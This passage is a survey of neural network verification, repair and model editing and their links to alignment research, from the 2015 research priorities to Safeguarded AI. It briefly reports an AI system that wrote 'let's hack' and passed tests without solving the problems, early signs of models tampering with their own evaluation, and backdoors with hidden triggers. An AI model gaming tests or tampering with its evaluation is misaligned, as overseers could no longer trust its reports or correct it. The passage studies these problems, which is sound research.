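Hatfield-Dodds disputes the fourth premise, objecting that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The results for GPT-2, which is much smaller, support this. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof is completely irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. That is a fair warning about hostile networks but goes too far for honestly trained ones.

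The objection about size is weaker if nobody tries to verify the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check each output, such as a program or a plan, and reject any that lacks a valid proof. The network can then remain a black box. AI systems have also become very good at writing formal proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023, so proving things is quickly getting easier. That makes the specification and the world model a larger share of the remaining problem.

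Replacing networks with verified code has a different limit, which is that people can't write code for everything they know how to do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people, gives the example of a physicist who can program a newly discovered way to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit code at the tasks it does best. People would therefore still need to make machine learning systems safe.

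Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. Ordinary testing methods rank lower. Property-based tests are at level 3, fuzzing that checks only outputs is at level 4, and fuzzing that also tries to cover the system's internal states is at level 5. The evidence on neuron coverage gives little reason to think that moving from level 4 to level 5 makes a network safer.

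### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds research on these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million and aims to show how fleets of AI agents could model and verify critical systems in software and the physical world. Its theory teams are meant to define a common language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Some of their projects are still active, including one led by Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the 2024 paper, on certifying AI agents. Others, including one on learning theory and one on neural network verification, are listed as closed, which may just mean that they finished.

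The programme has open funding for cybersecurity. This fits the arguments above, because security engineers can often state what an attacker must not be able to do, and the systems they protect consist largely of code. The stated aim is for AI agents to do the verifying. ARIA still describes the theory work as a basis for later verifying Safeguarded AI systems themselves, a goal that is much closer to the original proposal and much harder.

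### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that the whole project is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies mainly on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

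For example, no verifier can always tell whether a program will ever send a launch command. Suppose one could. For any program $M$ that sends no such command itself, we can write a new program that runs $M$ and then sends one. The new program sends the command if and only if $M$ stops, so the verifier could tell whether any such $M$ stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

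The theorem denies that there is one verifier for all programs:

$$\neg\,\exists V \;\forall M: \; V \text{ correctly decides whether } M \text{ is safe}.$$

The undecidability theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Turing proved his factorial program correct, and a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly will not launch anything. A feed-forward ReLU network always stops after a fixed number of steps, so questions about its linear pieces are decidable, though sometimes very slow to answer. A verifier is also allowed to answer "unknown". Developers who use only programs that come with a proof will reject some safe ones, but the theorem doesn't prevent them from proving useful programs safe.

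Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be verifiable, but extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can predict, for every such system, whether its safety will survive the next change. Designers can again avoid the general problem, by making the system refuse any change that lacks a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such restrictions sacrifice generality, and concludes that verifiable safety and true generality conflict. This conclusion follows if an AGI must by definition be free to change itself in any way. The theorems don't show how much useful ability a system would lose by accepting the restriction.

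Gödel's incompleteness theorem has a similarly limited effect. In any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, some true statements have no proof, and these may include statements about safety. Engineers can respond by building something whose safety they can prove.

### What engineers and alignment researchers each have to specify

Song and colleagues use the engineering distinction between *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether the specification is what people need. Software engineers and alignment researchers both struggle with validation, because what people write down differs from what they mean. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Song and colleagues describe a similar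 failure in an AI system that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems.

A human programmer asked to write a sorting function would hardly ever return the empty list, even if the specification allowed it, because programmers know what sorting is for and use common sense to fill the gaps. A training process that rewards passing the tests doesn't add this common sense, and more capable systems are better at finding the gaps. A loophole that would cause a rare bug in ordinary software can therefore become the system's main strategy. Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce the incentive to exploit loopholes by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely. A system that has done so gains nothing by optimizing further, unlike one that maximizes a score with no upper limit.

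The engineer's task is also narrower. A sorting program has a defined input and output, and a client who can say whether the result is acceptable. An assistant that works for millions of people can affect almost anything, and its users disagree about what it should do. Even one person's preferences conflict and change over time. Software clients also disagree and change their minds, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a client can usually settle a dispute by approving a list of requirements. Song and colleagues consider disagreement about AI behaviour fundamentally unsolvable and look instead for procedures that people accept, such as voting.

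Mistakes in a specification are also easier to correct in ordinary software. A bank that finds an error in its requirements can change the program without any interference from the program itself. Alignment researchers worry that AI systems may tamper with their own evaluation, and Song and colleagues report early signs of this in some language models. If a system can do this, its developers have to get right, before deployment, at least the part of the specification that protects their ability to correct it.

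Some alignment researchers therefore try to have AI systems learn what people want. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an AI system play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The AI system does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. The designers specify the rules of the game but not the goal. Behaviour alone can't identify that goal. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so no observation can rule it out, and many other, more plausible rewards also fit the same behaviour. To choose between them, the designers must assume something about how people's actions reflect their wishes. A proof that the system is beneficial relies on that assumption, and people who are tired, misinformed or under pressure may not fit it.

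## Repairing a trained network

When a program fails a test, a programmer finds the faulty lines and edits them. In *automated program repair*, a tool does the editing. GenProg, a well-known example, starts with tests that the program fails and tests that it passes. It makes small changes to lines that are likely to be faulty, runs the tests on each altered version and builds on the versions that do best. Without the tests that already passed, the tool could remove a bug by deleting the feature that contains it.

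Network repair applies the same idea to weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, state the goal as two conditions on the repaired network $f'$:

$$V(f') \le \tau, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(f') \ge \mathrm{acc}(f) - \epsilon.$$

$V$ measures the failure, for instance as the share of attacks that succeed, and $\tau$ is the highest value the developer will accept. The second condition limits how much accuracy the network may lose in the repair.

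### Retraining, fine-tuning and repair

Developers usually fix a network by adding its failures to the training data and retraining it, according to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025). Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, object that this can take days or weeks even for a modest image classifier, that the original data may be private or lost, and that the new network may have new bugs. Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of new examples. It takes less computation and doesn't need the original data, but the network may lose much of what it had learned. If either method fails, the developer can't tell whether no solution exists or the training settings were wrong.

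Repair tools pick out the few weights that seem responsible for a fault, or look for the smallest change that fixes it. Some researchers also count retraining on carefully chosen data as repair, so the boundary between repair and retraining is not sharp.

Sotoudeh and Thakur judge a repair by how many of the listed failures it fixes, how many similar failures it fixes, and how much correct behaviour it loses. Only the second measure is hard to cheat on. A developer could fix every listed failure and break nothing by storing those failures in a table with the right answers, but the network would do no better on new foggy pictures.

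### Searching for suspect weights

Arachne, which Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) presented in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, follows program repair closely. To find candidate weights to change, it looks only at those that lead into the last layer. It calculates how strongly each one affects the error on the failing inputs and how much it contributes to the output. It keeps a weight as a candidate unless another weight scores higher on both measures, which left about five weights per repair in the experiments.

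Arachne then searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation. A hundred candidate repairs move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best point any of them has visited. The score for a candidate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}} + 1}{L_{\text{neg}} + 1} + \frac{N_{\text{intact}} + 1}{L_{\text{pos}} + 1}.$$

$N_{\text{patched}}$ counts the failures that the candidate corrects, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ counts how many of 200 correctly handled inputs it still gets right. $L_{\text{neg}}$ and $L_{\text{pos}}$ are the network's losses on the failures and on the correctly handled inputs, so a candidate gets some credit for progress that hasn't yet changed an answer.

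Sohn and colleagues tried this on three networks that they had deliberately undertrained. Given a single failing input, Arachne fixed it in 20% of attempts for clothing, 63% for traffic signs and 37% for colour pictures. It never succeeded when they picked the weights at random, so the choice of weights matters. They also gave it five pictures of cats that the network had misclassified as dogs. Mistakes of this kind fell by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data, but the network also got more dogs wrong, so the repair had partly just moved the boundary between cats and dogs.

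Whether Arachne or retraining does better depends on the measure. On the second most common mistake in the colour pictures, retraining fixed 75% of the given failures and Arachne 44%. Retraining also produced the more accurate network in every case. But it usually made the network fail on at least one of the 200 inputs it had previously classified correctly, and Sohn and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it caused no such failures. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and retraining in 20%. A hospital that relies on a network's existing answers might prefer Arachne, while most other users would probably choose the higher accuracy.

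A later version, described in *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), uses a different search algorithm. Its patches corrected 61.3% of unseen cases of the targeted misbehaviour on average, compared with 10.2% for a rival method.

### The smallest change

Arachne protects only the behaviour that its 200 inputs cover. Another way to protect behaviour is to change the weights as little as possible.

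Suppose a network has one weight, $w = 1$, and outputs $wx$, so the input 2 gives 2. If that output must be at most 1, then $2w \le 1$, and the smallest repair is $w = 0.5$. This also changes the output for the input 1 from 1 to 0.5, which the requirement did not call for. If the input 1 must also give at least 0.8, then $w$ has to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.5, so no repair of this weight exists. Fine-tuning would settle on some compromise without showing that the requirements conflict, but a solver can prove that they do.

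Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, used a verifier to find such repairs in larger networks. A verifier normally takes the weights as fixed and searches for an input. They fixed the inputs and searched for a change to the weights. If $a$ is the list of numbers that reaches a layer for a given input, and $\Delta$ is the change to that layer's weights $W$, the layer computes

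$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((W + \Delta)\,a\big).$$

Since $a$ is known, this expression and the layers after it form a new ReLU network whose input is $\Delta$. A verifier can determine whether any $\Delta$ below a given size produces the right answers, and repeating the check with different size limits narrows the range that contains the smallest such $\Delta$. The method can change only one layer, because changing two would multiply unknowns together. It also needs a copy of the network for every input to be repaired, so the problem soon becomes very hard as inputs are added.

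Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with 97% accuracy and 100 watermarks. Watermarks are odd pictures that a network's maker trains it to label in a particular way, so that the maker can recognise stolen copies. They looked for the smallest change to the last layer that would alter the label of one watermark. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, accuracy fell to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum of all the changes, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case.

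A small change to a network's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour. Even the provably smallest change that alters the answer for one picture can lower accuracy by ten percentage points. Watermarks are designed to be hard to remove, so fixing ordinary mistakes may reduce accuracy less.

They also tried to repair one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. After each repair, a verifier checked the property again, and they added any new counterexample to the list of inputs to fix. They stopped the process after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to changes in several layers.

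### Provable repair with a linear program

These repair problems are so hard because changing a weight in a ReLU network can change both how steeply a neuron's output rises and where the neuron switches on. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx - 1)$ with $w = 1$ is on when $x$ exceeds 1. Raising $w$ to 2 makes its output rise more steeply, but it also makes the neuron switch on at 0.5. A solver that changes weights therefore has to keep track of every neuron that might switch.

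Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two roles by making two copies of the network. One copy, the *activation channel*, only determines which neurons are on. The other, the *value channel*, computes the output using the first copy's on/off pattern. Before the repair, the pair behaves exactly like the original network. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel unchanged. In the example, the neuron with $w = 2$ now outputs $2x - 1$ when $x$ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise.

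The on/off pattern for any given input therefore never changes, and the output is linear in the change $\Delta$:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. Many requirements are also linear. "The score for squirrel must be at least as high as every other score", for instance, is a list of inequalities $A_x f'(x) \le b_x$. The smallest repair is the solution of

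$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\big(f(x) + J_x\,\Delta\big) \le b_x \ \text{ for every listed input } x.$$

If the size of $\Delta$ is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For the one-weight network, $f(2) = 2$ and $J_2 = 2$. Minimising $|\Delta|$ subject to $2 + 2\Delta \le 1$ gives $\Delta = -0.5$. The requirement on input 1 adds the constraint $1 + \Delta \ge 0.8$, and the solver detects that no solution exists.

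The method can also repair a network on infinitely many inputs at once. The regions in which the on/off pattern stays the same don't move during the repair, and the network is linear inside each one, so if the output is acceptable at every corner of a region, it is acceptable throughout. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a network on whole lines of images, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. A hundred such lines had 16,024 corners to check.

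If the program has a solution, the repaired network meets the requirement on every listed input or region, and the change to that layer is the smallest that works. If the program has no solution, no repair of this form exists for that layer, though one might exist for another layer. Like other proofs about networks, these results assume exact arithmetic. The method doesn't guarantee anything about unlisted inputs, so the network may no longer handle them correctly. The version for regions requires a piecewise linear network, and in practice the regions have to be lines or flat slices, because finding the corners in higher dimensions takes too long.

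The repaired network is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network. In the example, the repaired neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 1, which an ordinary ReLU's output never does. Such a jump could make the network less robust for inputs near the jump.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on three tasks. One used 752 photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and another, an aircraft task, used an ACAS Xu network.

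| Task and method | Listed failures | Similar failures | Correct behaviour lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, provable repair | all fixed | not measured | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| Photographs, fine-tuning | all fixed | not measured | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
| Foggy digits, provable repair | all fixed, along whole lines | accuracy up 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, faster learning rate | no guarantee between sampled points | up 37.7 points | 31.4 points |
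| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, slower learning rate | no guarantee between sampled points | up 60.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Aircraft, provable repair | all fixed, on 10 slices | 5,176 of 5,466 fixed | 0 of 5,466 inputs |
| Aircraft, fine-tuning | errors in the sample rose from 3 to 181 | 5,250 of 5,466 fixed | 650 of 5,466 inputs |

Provable repair did very well on the listed failures and on preserving correct behaviour. The photograph result makes it look a little better than it is, because it comes from the layer whose repair did the least damage. On foggy digits, the better fine-tuning run fixed many more of the similar failures than provable repair did, with almost the same loss of correct behaviour, and took 1.6 seconds instead of 11 minutes. Fine-tuning is risky, though, because the other run did worse and differed only in its learning rate. A developer who can try several settings may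 well do better with fine-tuning, unless they need the guarantee.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also note that they repaired more than 150,000 corner points of the aircraft network in under 30 seconds, while Goldberger and colleagues took days to repair three. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Goldberger and colleagues were trying to establish the property for all five inputs together, and a verifier was checking it when they gave up. The 10 slices cover only a tiny part of that space.

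### Side effects in an independent comparison

Developers of repair methods mostly tested them on different networks and in different ways. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which practitioners gave this inconsistency as a reason for not using the methods. Some developers had used test data to make the repairs. The practitioners also feared that a repair would damage other properties, such as robustness and fairness.

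You and colleagues therefore ran 16 methods on five image datasets, with separate data for repair, selection and testing. The methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17% on average. Those that change particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that change particular neurons lowered it by 1.01%. These results count against the idea behind Arachne, that a focused repair does less harm. However, three of the six retraining methods cut accuracy by more than 10% on at least one dataset, and the average seems to leave out those runs, so it may be too high.

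Results also got worse as networks grew. Arachne corrected 12.7% of mistakes on the test data for a small digit classifier, 5.4% for a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% for a 249-layer ImageNet classifier. The 61.3% reported in 2023 covers only the kind of mistake that each patch targeted, so it doesn't contradict these figures. The multi-layer method by Refaeli and Katz ran out of memory on the ImageNet classifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method was not among the 16.

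No single repair method fixed mistakes well, raised accuracy and also left the network's other properties intact. Apricot, which adjusts weights by comparing the network with copies trained on parts of the data, cut the success rate of attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier by about two thirds. But the repaired network got 5.4% of the test images wrong that the original had got right. For someone who has learned when to trust the old network, these new errors could be more dangerous than a slightly lower accuracy.

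### Repair methods from 2025–26

Much research on repair now deals with attacks and unfairness as well as ordinary mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested their method, SHARPEN, on *backdoors*. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding marked pictures to the training data, so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the mark appears. SHARPEN estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong answer using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It then tries random changes to the most suspicious weights and gradually learns which weights should change together.

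On a CIFAR-10 classifier, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of three kinds of backdoor by 98.73% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.95%. In SHARPEN's tests on adversarial examples, APRNN, a later provable method, lowered accuracy by as much as 33.98%. To find the suspicious neurons in a backdoored network, SHARPEN compares it with a clean version from before the attack. This seriously limits the backdoor results, because a developer who still has the clean version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

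Other researchers are trying to extend the guarantees beyond listed inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to guide repairs that stop a network from discriminating between individuals, and reports that the repair generalised to as much as 93.16% of the input space. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights alone and alters the activations of selected neurons while the network runs. Changing a single layer this way improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average.

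### Editing facts in language models

Researchers who work on language models have a similar technique called *model editing*, which changes what a model states as fact without retraining it. The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. It can, for example, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME treats the weights $W$ of one middle layer as a store that turns a key $k$, which represents the subject, into a value $v$, which represents what the model knows about it. To store a new value $v^*$ for the key $k^*$, it sets

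$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. This gives $W'k^* = v^*$ exactly and disturbs the values for ordinary keys as little as possible. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Editing researchers use nearly the same three measures as Sotoudeh and Thakur. *Reliability* is whether the model gives the new answer, *generality* is whether it also does so when the question is put differently, and *locality* is whether unrelated answers stay the same. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports these scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on a dataset of false facts called CounterFact:

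| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0 | 3.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.3 | 58.3 | 77.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 46.7 | 95.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.1 | 62.6 | 98.6 |
| GRACE | 99.6 | 3.8 | 98.6 |

GRACE stores its edits as separate key-value pairs, like a table of known failures, and its generality is barely better than that of the unedited model. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect the model's existing knowledge, and it did best overall. Editing a fact also tends not to update what follows from it. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning, ROME scored 22.9 for generality, compared with 25.1 for the unedited model and 44.1 for fine-tuning.

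Damage can build up when a model receives many edits in a row. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) cites findings that editing harms a model's general abilities and that large-scale editing leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) cites a finding that a few edits can make a model collapse. A high locality score after one edit is therefore weak evidence that the model will be undamaged after a thousand edits.

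ROME and provable repair both make the smallest change to one layer that meets a linear requirement, but this similarity doesn't show that either came from the other. The clearest link in the citations is *Editable Neural Networks*, a 2020 machine learning paper by Sinitsin and colleagues about training networks so that they are easy to correct later. Sotoudeh and Thakur discuss it, test on the same collection of difficult photographs, and take their fine-tuning baseline from it. You and colleagues include its method among their 16 methods. Repair researchers therefore knew early work on editing and compared their own methods with it.

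There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. The 2025 paper on editing anchor compression also cites Sinitsin and colleagues, but that citation connects it to machine learning, not program repair. None of these citations is evidence that ROME or MEMIT drew on repair research. Arachne, which was explicitly modeled on program repair, appeared in December 2019, only months before *Editable Neural Networks* was presented at ICLR. The two lines of work probably began separately, although later editing methods may have borrowed from repair.

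## Where the methods met alignment research

Some alignment researchers borrowed openly from software testing and verification, although model editing may have developed independently of program repair. The borrowing began in 2015, two years before Reluplex and DeepXplore appeared, and at first consisted mostly of proof methods.

### The 2015 priorities

After a 2015 conference on the future of AI, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew up a list of work that might keep AI beneficial, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Their list, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), divides the technical work on robustness into verification, validity, security and control. The first two match engineers' distinction between verification and validation. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control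 means being able to correct it if its developers built it wrong.

Russell and colleagues took their model for verification from ordinary software, in particular seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. They hoped that developers could prove facts about the parts of an AI system and combine them into guarantees about the whole.

They were clear about how little such a guarantee might be worth. A verification theorem has the form

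$$\text{environment satisfies } \phi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviour satisfies } \psi.$$

A system with such a proof can still do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world, or if $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Nobody can verify $\psi$ itself, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to compare it with. This argument was in print before the Guaranteed Safe AI programme existed, and critics later made much the same point as their main objection to it.

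Long-term alignment research also has to consider AI systems that rewrite themselves, a problem few software engineers face. Ideally, such a system would prove that its successor is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so an AI system can't simply certify a successor that reasons the way it does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, was already talking to software engineers by 2014. That year it published *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview with a researcher at the Irish Software Engineering Research Centre.

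### Three grants for verification

Funding followed within months, mostly from Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Three were mainly about formal verification, and their grants went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University ($200,000), Alex Aiken of Stanford ($100,813) and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge ($36,750). These grants made up about 5% of the $6.5 million total given in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

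A fourth grantee, Stefano Ermon, wanted "certificates" of accuracy for probabilistic reasoning, an idea taken from verification. Bas Steunebrink, by contrast, argued that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions. He proposed that such machines make small, reversible changes and test each one against experience.

Platzer's grant led to the most work. He already had a tool, KeYmaera, for proving properties of machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) reports that the grant supported major improvements to KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, including the first public release of the source code. The grant also supported a method for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

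*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts with a proof about a simple physical model. For a car following another car, the proof identifies when the following car can safely accelerate and when it must brake. While the model fits what the car observes, the learning program may choose only among actions the proof allows. If a monitor detects that the model no longer fits, the program may try other actions, and one version tries to return to a situation the model covers.

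They compared this with ordinary learning in a simulation, starting the trained car from 12,848 different situations.

| After 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the proof | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The guarantee held, and the car also followed the one ahead well more often. But in 96% of cases it stayed safe mainly by braking too much and losing the car ahead, which the proof allowed because it required only that the car never crash. When Fulton and Platzer randomly disturbed the car's position in 5% of steps, breaking the model's assumptions, the car with the proof crashed from 5 starting situations and the car without it crashed from 10,561.

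According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a major drawback of such methods is that they learn only from quantities people have defined by hand, such as the distance to the next car. A real car has to get those quantities from a camera. Research continues, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites this work, but this research belongs more to the safety of robots and vehicles than to alignment.

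Aiken proposed to write programs for probabilistic reasoning together with proofs that they obey the laws of probability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes the plan but lists no results. Selsam, Liang and Dill did similar work at Stanford. Their 2017 paper, *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, presented Certigrad, a program for training neural networks that comes with a machine-checked proof. The paper acknowledges a grant from the institute but doesn't name the grant holder, so Certigrad may or may not have come from Aiken's project.

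Training needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. When a model involves random choices, the program can only estimate it from samples $X$. The theorem about Certigrad says that for any model $g$ with parameters $\theta$ that meets certain conditions, the estimates are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g, X)\big].$$

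Selsam and colleagues show how a proof exposes bugs with the function $\log(1 + e^x)$. Suppose a programmer gives its derivative as $1/(1+e^x)$. The proof assistant, a program that checks each step, reduces the claim to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for nearly every $x$, and the right-hand side is the correct answer. The same process revealed two errors in their own short routine for reusing earlier results. Certigrad took only 7% longer per pass through the data than TensorFlow on a small image model. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the matrix library that Certigrad runs on has no proof.

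Verification works best on code with an exact specification, such as code that computes gradients. Its value for alignment is limited, because a program can compute every gradient correctly and still train a network to do something its developers never wanted.

Kumar's project was the closest to alignment research and the hardest. He wanted to build a toy agent that reasons about its own successors. One way around Gödel's theorem is *model polymorphism*, in which the agent proves that an action is safe for some unspecified number of further steps instead of for all time. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports that Kumar's team tried to implement this in a simulated world called Botworld. They built much of the necessary infrastructure, but proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection turned out to be a massive undertaking.

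By 2017, Kumar had doubts about the wider use of proof. In their conference slides from that year, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein call proofs for AI "premature" because the specifications are still unclear. Kumar later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher, so the grant may have been more effective at recruiting a formal methods researcher to alignment than at introducing the methods themselves.

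Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the programme as a whole produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees organised or attended 87 workshops. The foundation, which had contributed $1.186 million, had become more worried that some applicants labelled work as safety research when they would have done it anyway. It named no projects, but the worry is easy to apply to verification, where a researcher can add "AI" to an existing plan without changing much.

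Tegmark still favours the 2023 plan to have AI systems write ordinary code with proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports success on 82% of such tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

### Christiano on worst-case performance

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. He argued that good average performance isn't enough for a powerful AI system, because a single severe failure could do irreversible damage. The system he asked for could make ordinary mistakes as long as it never did anything catastrophic.

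Christiano considered three existing lines of research that might help, and described himself as an outsider to all of them:

1. In *adversarial training*, an opponent searches for inputs on which the system behaves unacceptably, and developers train the system on what it finds.
2. In verification, a program tries to prove that no such input exists.
3. With interpretability, people study how the system works internally and look for signs that it could behave unacceptably.

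Adversarial testing, verification and interpretability each have a weakness. Adversarial testers can miss an input, for example when a system misbehaves only if it sees a password they don't know. Verification would cover that input, but someone has to define unacceptable behavior first. Interpretability might reveal the trigger, but only if people understand the system well enough. The three methods can also help each other. A tool for reading a network's internal states could give testers a better target, or give verifiers something more useful to prove than that small changes to an image don't change how the network classifies it.

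Later alignment work adopted the adversarial part of these methods more than the proofs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, addresses the password problem by letting the adversary describe a kind of input without producing one. The developers would then estimate how likely the system is to behave unacceptably on inputs of that kind. This resembles a verifier that reasons about a whole region of inputs at once, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof.

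In 2022, researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid people to find injuries that it missed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that after the classifier was trained on these failures, people needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new one with a software tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. Failures had become harder to find, but people could still find one within an hour, so the classifier was far from having a worst-case guarantee.

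### DeepMind's programme for robust and verified AI

Pushmeet Kohli led a DeepMind team working on these problems. The team's post *Towards Robust and Verified AI* (DeepMind, 2019) started from software debugging. It argued that a score on held-out data shows only average performance, and proposed three ways to find or remove the remaining bugs: adversarial testing, training for robustness, and formal verification.

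If a driving agent crashes once in 100,000 trips, random testing takes about 100,000 trips to find a single crash. To find crashes with fewer trips, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, in a 2018 paper, studied earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which crash much more often. They trained a program on those crashes to predict which situations are dangerous, then tested the final agent mostly in those situations.

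Testing only the dangerous cases would exaggerate the failure rate, so each result gets a weight. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ in the test, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbb{I}(\text{failure at } x)\right].$$

Suppose all the crashes happen in 1% of situations, and the agent crashes in one in 1,000 of those. If half the test trips come from that 1%, the tester sees a crash about every 2,000 trips. Each crash is then weighted by 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, which gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. In experiments with simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, this method found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The method depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its predecessors.

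For the second approach, the team developed the interval-based certified training that Gowal and colleagues made practical in 2018. For the third, a 2021 talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes algorithms by the team and outside collaborators that could verify networks that previously could not be verified. Both became part of mainstream verification research, so the programme did well as a contribution to that field.

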